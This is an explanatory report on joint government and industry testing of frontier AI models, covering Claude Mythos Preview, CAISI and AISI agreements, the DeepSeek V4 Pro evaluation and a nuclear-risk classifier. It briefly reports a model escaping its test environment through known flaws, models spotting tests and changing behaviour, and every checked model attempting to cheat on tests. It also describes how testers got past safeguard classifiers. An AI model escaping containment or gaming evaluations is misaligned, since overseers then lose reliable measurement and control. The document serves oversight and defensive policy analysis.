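# Joint government and industry testing of frontier AI models for cybersecurity, fraud and national security risk

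## What joint testing is and what each party brings to it

In joint testing of frontier AI models, government agencies, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators pool their resources to find out what harm an advanced model could do and how well its protections prevent it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A critical infrastructure operator runs a service society depends on, such as a bank, hospital, water utility or power grid. Two government bodies do much of the testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both were working with developers well before 2026, but the work became urgent in April of that year, when a developer held back a model because of how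 well it could hack.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and said that it would not make the model generally available. The *System Card* (2026), which sets out Anthropic's tests of the model, gives hacking ability as the main reason. With little human guidance, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working attacks on some of them. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for cyber defence. A footnote adds that Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release.

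Financial authorities responded quickly. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders three days later. The Bank of England planned talks with financial firms, the British Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said on 14 April that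 central banks and regulators had to understand the model quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

Hassett's and Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on whether the government had a say in the model's release or Anthropic was deciding for itself. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to delay public release until officials had worked everything out. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, mentioned continuing discussions with US officials but tied the wider release of such models to progress on safeguards. Anthropic has since offered Mythos-level ability more broadly through its Claude Fable models, which carry safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

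Some people thought the alarm was overdone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed it as "drama", according to *That Mythos Moment*, an overview by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines the case made by other sceptics, who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. The benchmark scores are a fair reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence that the alarm was overdone, since a capable model may do little visible harm while its safeguards hold or while attackers are still learning to use it. Anthropic was also describing its own product, and few outsiders could check the description. AISI was able to check it because it had been tracking models' hacking skills since 2023, and it found that Mythos Preview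 was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network.

### What each party holds and lacks

Government agencies know things about attackers and weapons that companies do not, and some of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the company's government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). The gap is widest for nuclear weapons, where a private company may be unable to tell a harmless physics answer from a dangerous one. Anthropic worked on that problem with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the two sides' strengths as complementary. CAISI can test in classified settings and draw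 on specialists from across government, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

Agencies also have legal authority, though more over banks than over AI models. American regulators, for instance, require banks to hold some capital in case of cyberattacks. Agencies do not have the models themselves, so CAISI tests unreleased ones under agreements with the companies that build them.

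Only developers can provide snapshots of a model from different stages of training, versions without safeguards, and the design of the safeguards. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied tools and safeguard details that were not public. Developers also have logs, which can show patterns across many customers that no single customer could see. Anthropic monitors Mythos Preview for three kinds of use: work that is almost never innocent, such as building computer worms; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great damage, such as writing attacks; and common tasks with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. But a developer cannot see into a customer's network, and it has a commercial interest in the result of any test it runs on its own models.

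Operators, such as banks and power companies, hold the real systems. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* whether the model could break into a well-defended organisation. Operators know which defences they run, which old machines they cannot easily replace and which suppliers they rely on. Banks also hold fraud data, such as the payments that customers later report as scams.

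Operators have a duty to keep services running. In May 2026 the FCA (Britain's Financial Conduct Authority), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly told financial firms that they should be able to repair software flaws faster and in larger numbers, and to recover quickly from disruption. The authorities described this as a reminder of existing expectations. They want firms to have operational resilience, which is the ability to keep essential services running through a disruption and to recover from it.

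But an operator with a duty to protect its systems may not have access to the model. Bailey said at the end of May that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. AISI had published its evaluation by then, but a government's general finding about a model does not show which of a bank's machines are exposed.

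### The basic kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. In one such evaluation, AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attack and defence) and counted the steps the model completed.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections stop misuse. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and AISI tried to get past the classifiers it uses to screen for attempts to defeat its protections. They found weaknesses, and Anthropic repaired some and redesigned part of the screening system in response to another. Safeguard and capability evaluations can lead to opposite conclusions about risk, because a very capable model may have strong protections, and a model with no protections may be too weak to help an attacker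 much.

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find weaknesses. An electricity company, for example, is red-teaming when it hires specialists to break into its own network. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls simulated attacks of this kind penetration testing, a narrower term. When red-teaming involves an AI model, testers may attack the model, looking for inputs that make it misbehave, or use it to attack something else.

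Pre-deployment access, which a developer gives outside testers before releasing a model, is often short. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Long access also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one tested.

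Containment means the technical limits that keep a tested model from affecting anything outside the test. A simple example is a cyber range with no internet connection. How well these limits work depends on how carefully people build them. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was highly capable of using known flaws and configuration mistakes to escape its test environment, but that it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured.

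### Reduced safeguards and misleading scores

A model that refuses to attack a test network scores zero even if it is able to carry out the attack, and someone who later bypasses its safeguards could use that ability. For this reason, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic has supplied government testers with versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The unprotected version shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. It also gives testers a starting point from which they can work up through progressively stronger safeguards to find where their attacks stop working.

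Handing over such a version is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester could use it for a real attack, and that a leak of the testers' findings would help other attackers. They think developers can manage most of these risks with controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened what, confidentiality agreements and testing on the developer's own premises. They concede that these controls take up staff time and that some companies have few people with the right experience.

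Even with the safeguards removed, a low score may understate what a model can do, because the result also depends on the tools, instructions, time and computing power the model gets. Specialists call the task of drawing out a model's abilities elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model that leaves out how the testers ran it is only a claim about one test set-up.

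Computing power shows the effect most clearly. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a model may use on a task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that success on AISI's hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the paper's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If a government had set its danger line at 20%, the same model would cross it at around 14 million tokens, and a tester who stopped at 10 million would report it as safe.

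A single run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run, but costs add up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's later work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model tested could finish one of the institute's simulated networks on fewer than 30 million tokens. It recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still climbing when the test ends, the score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The gains from extra computing power look largest in work such as hacking and programming, where a model can check its own results and try again. On a medical benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

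Models can also distort a score. Some can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as the final score.

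### The risks under test

Cyberattacks target computer systems, so testers check whether a model can find flaws, exploit them and move through a network. A criminal who defrauds a pensioner by persuading them to transfer savings may not need a software flaw, so a test on a simulated network would miss that danger. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists crime and fraud among the established misuses of AI.

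The failure of an essential service is a consequence that can occur without an attacker. A rushed software repair can stop a payment system just as an intruder can, so the British authorities asked firms to limit the operational risks of faster repairs. Here the test measures how the organisation copes, including how long the service is down and whether staff can restore it.

National security risks include help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as well as attacks by hostile states. The correct answers to test questions on these subjects may be secret, which limits who can write and mark the tests.

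A bank could face the first three at once. Intruders could use a model to break into its systems, steal customer records and use them to trick customers into sending money. If the bank then shut down its payment system to stop the intrusion, people would be unable to pay their rent or receive their wages.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Joint tests differ so much in purpose and secrecy that their results are hard to compare directly. It is easier to compare the arrangements under which the tests are run, using five questions.

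1. Who gets access? A developer may admit one government agency, a group of chosen companies or anyone who passes a check. Anthropic moved towards the last of these in October 2026, when it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify.

2. On what terms? Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people often run together: how deeply testers can look into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. On depth, a tester with black-box access can only put questions to the model and read its output, though the version supplied may have no safeguards. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens them fully. Terms also cover secrecy, payment and whether either side may walk away.

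3. What is tested? It may be the model's ability, its safeguards or an operator's own defences, and a good result on one says little about the others.

4. Who learns the result? By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never seen. AISI published its main findings on Mythos Preview within weeks. Between secrecy and publication there is the private briefing, such as the one on weaknesses in the financial system's cyber defences that Anthropic agreed to give members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

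5. What happens next? A finding may lead a developer to rebuild a safeguard or hold back a model, and an operator to repair its software. It may also lead to nothing, if nobody who learns of it has both the power and the duty to act.

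## The US testing centre's agreements with five AI companies

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before the public can use them. All five companies signed voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The other three signed on 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

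### From safety institute to standards centre

The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release, and called for joint research on how to measure and reduce the models' risks. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI published accounts of both evaluations.

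In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. Tests for dangerous abilities continued, but with an added purpose. NIST says the agreements are meant to prompt voluntary product improvements and also to show the government where the country stands in international AI competition. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

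CAISI then renegotiated its existing agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Press accounts differ on which companies this involved. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* names the three new signatories instead. MeriTalk's version fits NIST's wording better, because NIST referred to partnerships it had already announced.

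### How an evaluation runs

The developer gives CAISI access to a model that is not yet on sale, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The tests focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news summary of the May 2026 announcement.

Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small civilian office, access to people who work on weapons, disease and foreign hackers. Through the taskforce, the NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, had a part in CAISI's evaluations before the president gave it a larger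 role of its own.

Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI would test the companies' models in classified facilities, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. How often CAISI uses these facilities is not public.

CAISI then gives the developer its findings, and the developer decides what to change. The agreements also cover testing after release, which is useful because developers adjust their safeguards after launch and a model may become more capable when someone connects it to better tools.

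The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, or any controls it expected to impose after a bad result. NIST's announcement leaves several practical matters open:

- how long before release a developer must provide a model, and how long CAISI may keep testing it
- whether a developer must submit every major model or may choose
- whether CAISI can ask for a delay, and what happens if the developer refuses
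- which other agencies receive the findings, and whether the developer can object to their publication
- how either side can end the agreement

A short access period would limit the developer as well as the testers, because a company that gets its results just before launch has little time to act on them.

Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents them partly as research into better test methods, to which the company will contribute its experience of running AI systems at large scale. CAISI also develops tests with companies outside the five. It has had a research agreement since February 2025 with Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations, and their first joint product appeared in October 2026.

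That product is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale kept the questions out of public view so that developers could not train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging the questions' quality.

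### The safeguard tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and AISI had attacked their products. Their accounts are the clearest public record of how developers respond to CAISI's findings.

OpenAI described two projects. In the first, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. It needs different tests from a chatbot because an outsider who gains control of it can act as the user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have allowed this in some circumstances. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

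In the second project, AISI tested whether the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would stop someone seeking help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and let it see the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve its safeguards.

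When CAISI and AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers, the company let them see the scores the classifiers gave each attempted attack. A tester who sees the scores learns how close an attempt came to working, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether it worked. This lets the tester find a weak point in far fewer attempts.

These are the companies' accounts of their own products, so they may leave out weaknesses that remained. Even so, they show that government testers found problems the developers had missed, and that close access helped. The one-day repair shows that a developer can act quickly when the fault is in ordinary software. Weaknesses in how a model responds to requests are usually harder to remove, because a change that blocks one phrasing may not block others.

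### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026 but had published detailed results for only a few models. These were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and three sets of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model that Moonshot AI released that November, and CAISI also published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

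The Chinese evaluations may not be among the 40. NIST gave that figure while describing work under its agreements with developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no such agreement. CAISI did not need one to test their models, because both companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The published reports therefore show how CAISI measures a model but give little information about how it works with a company.

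### A published evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the best American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), scoring each model by the percentage of tasks it solved.

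| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| Programming | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
| Programming | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | no result | 63 | 46 |
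| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |

The hacking benchmark consists of 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented cloud computers with the company's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, to check that it had set the model up properly. It had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop those on which the model did well.

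To turn the scores into a single ranking, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance if the task is easier. CAISI converts ability to a points scale on which every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

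By DeepSeek's own published figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro came close to the leading models, or beat some of them, in mathematics and science, but it fell well behind on PortBench, on the hacking puzzles and on a version of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test that few outsiders have seen. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to well-known tests, or train it on their answers without meaning to. The private tests may also require skills that the model lacks.

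The eight-month figure is based on a single score for overall ability, so it doesn't show how the models' strengths differ by subject. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solved far fewer hacking puzzles. The hacking score matters more than the average for judging the danger of cyberattacks, but it is one of the less certain numbers in the evaluation because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles on DeepSeek's model and estimated the results for the rest. CAISI gave the models equal token budgets on each of its hacking and programming tests, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the budget of about a million tokens per hacking puzzle is small compared with those in AISI's experiments, so all four models might do better with more.

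CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek's model with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where a comparison was possible. In 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. CAISI's brief includes tracking international competition, which might tempt it to favour American companies, so it deserves credit for publishing a result that didn't favour them.

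### CAISI after Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the main decision about which models are dangerously good at hacking. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

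The pause was either partial or over by July, when CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

Six days later CAISI and AISI jointly published test results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after its release and before its weights were due to become available. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a test of writing attacks for known browser flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.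 The two institutes had tested the American models in this comparison with safeguards switched off, so some developers were still giving government testers special access after the order.

CAISI still publishes some work, although the Associated Press reported in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. The model evaluations published since June concern Chinese models and can appear within days of a model's release. The government's findings on unreleased models from American companies remain private.

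CAISI has also lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The AP describes the centre as tiny and says staff have left. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. By the autumn it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

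Two former officials told the AP that the government had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and if people stopped trusting the centre's findings, more money would not make up for that.

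In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make it harder for a commerce secretary to redirect the centre. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI, which suggests that at least one developer whose models it tests finds it useful.

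### The case for a civilian centre and the case for the NSA

The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, far more resources than CAISI and knowledge of what foreign governments are attempting. Secrecy also has a purpose, because a public report that a model writes working attacks despite its safeguards helps criminals choosing a model as well as the companies they might attack. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials ordered the pause amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

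But CAISI could already draw on much of this expertise, since the NSA belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce and the agreements allow classified testing. The dispute is therefore mainly about which agency makes the decisions and how much it tells others. Secrecy is easier to defend for attack methods and unrepaired flaws than for overall scores, which CAISI and AISI published for Kimi K3 without explaining how to carry out an attack.

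Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued for publishing findings in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) wrote that open findings help other researchers build better tests and businesses avoid unsafe models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI, which he said should publish as much as possible.

Companies may also be more willing to cooperate with a civilian centre. Nextgov/FCW reported that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI the right place for this work because it can bring companies together on a voluntary basis. Companies might be warier of the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work and so can have reasons to keep a software flaw secret. A civilian centre can also cover chemistry and biology, which lie outside the NSA's main expertise.

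Publishing reports can also discourage cooperation. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model may not want competitors to read about the model's weaknesses, and under a voluntary agreement it could stop lending. Delaying the reports and removing sensitive details would address much of this concern, and the joint evaluations of 2024 are a precedent.

Doubts about the government as a whole affect both agencies. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that agency cuts and contradictory decisions have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. CAISI's turnover of directors supports that view, and moving decisions to the NSA makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. The move may also weaken the feedback that made the 2025 safeguard tests useful. Budd's letter notes that the order lets the NSA's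 director decide when to share assessments with developers, so a company could submit a model without learning what the government found.

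## The nuclear weapons classifier built by Anthropic and a US nuclear agency

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that identifies conversations in which someone may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread. Government experts helped build this safeguard, whereas in CAISI's tests that year they looked for weaknesses in safeguards that developers had already built.

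### Why neither side could build it alone

The physics of nuclear reactors also applies to nuclear weapons, so a question about it may come from an engineering student or from someone planning a weapon. Telling the two apart can require classified knowledge. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret until officials declassify it, and an official may reveal a secret just by confirming that a chatbot's answer is correct. The NNSA therefore could not give Anthropic a list of dangerous facts and ask the company to block them.

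Anthropic also had to protect its users' private conversations. Real conversations would have been the most realistic test material, but sharing them would have shown a nuclear weapons agency what users had asked. Anthropic called the gap between a national security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project, harder than the engineering.

### From secret tests to shared warning signs

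Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been tested in a top secret environment. The NNSA then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow classified testing, but the NNSA has the most expertise in nuclear weapons.

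Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, so the public cannot tell whether either model gave dangerous answers. President Biden had told agencies to test AI in classified settings, and Axios doubted that such partnerships would survive the change to President Trump. This partnership continued, and after about a year of red-teaming the two sides began work on a safeguard.

NNSA staff used what they had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. Anthropic's staff then turned it into a classifier that screens conversations in real time, much as a spam filter screens email.

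To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the prompts' correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and it and the NNSA repeated the process.

Anthropic received indicators, examples and corrections, and the NNSA received test results. The NNSA did not share its classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not share its user conversations with the NNSA.

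A list that Anthropic's team is allowed to read cannot include the secret facts that make some questions dangerous, so the classifier may miss a question that looks ordinary to anyone who does not know those facts.

### The published test results

The test set held more than 300 synthetic prompts and none from real users, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier passed the other 5.2% of dangerous prompts as harmless.

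Anthropic did not say how many prompts were of each type, but its percentages allow an estimate. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts. If h is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300, that makes about 220 dangerous prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but that is too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would get a perfect score on 80 prompts almost half the time, and one that wrongly flags 3.7% would do so about 5% of the time (0.963^80).

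### Why a small false-positive rate matters

Dangerous questions are very rare, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. If 100 of every million conversations that touch on nuclear subjects were dangerous (an invented figure, since the true share is not public), a classifier with Anthropic's detection rate would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it wrongly flagged the other 999,900.

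| False-positive rate | False alarms | Dangerous conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%, someone reviewing the flagged conversations would read about 105 harmless ones for every dangerous one. Overlooking the effect of this rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. Anthropic's test could not reveal the problem because about three-quarters of its prompts were dangerous.

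The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor guide. A classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the million conversations correctly without catching anybody.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Blocking the answer would keep legitimate information from thousands of students and journalists, while sending the conversation for review would only take up reviewers' time and cause some loss of privacy. Anthropic described its classifier as a monitoring tool, which suggests that flagged conversations are reviewed rather than blocked.

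### What happened in live traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's real traffic. That percentage limits how many dangerous conversations the classifier can catch. If it checked one conversation in ten, it would catch at most about 9.5% of the dangerous ones.

The classifier soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then cleared them using hierarchical summarization, which looks at many flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier.

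A second check of this kind can help a great deal. In the invented example, the classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations could be followed by a review that dismisses 99% of false alarms and keeps 95% of correct flags. About 100 false alarms and 90 dangerous conversations would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be correct, but the review would miss another five dangerous conversations. Reviewing conversations in groups probably works better when a news event prompts many people to ask similar things than when one researcher asks an unusual question.

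The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running, sent to Claude during routine tests. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic set because the red-teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any, and someone with a real plan would have more reason to disguise it.

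Anthropic said that the classifier performed well in live use but gave no rates. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations passed without a flag. The company also judged which flagged conversations were harmless itself. Conversations about the news are easy to judge, but judging a technical question may require an expert with classified knowledge, and the NNSA does not see users' conversations.

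### Objections and replies

The synthetic prompts may have made the test too easy. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA had also supplied the indicators on which the classifier was based, so the test may have contained mostly the kinds of question the classifier was designed to spot. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, while Anthropic's account mentions them only for testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the score is too high. Repeatedly adjusting the classifier can also inflate its score unless the last round of testing uses new prompts, and Anthropic did not report whether the last round used new ones.

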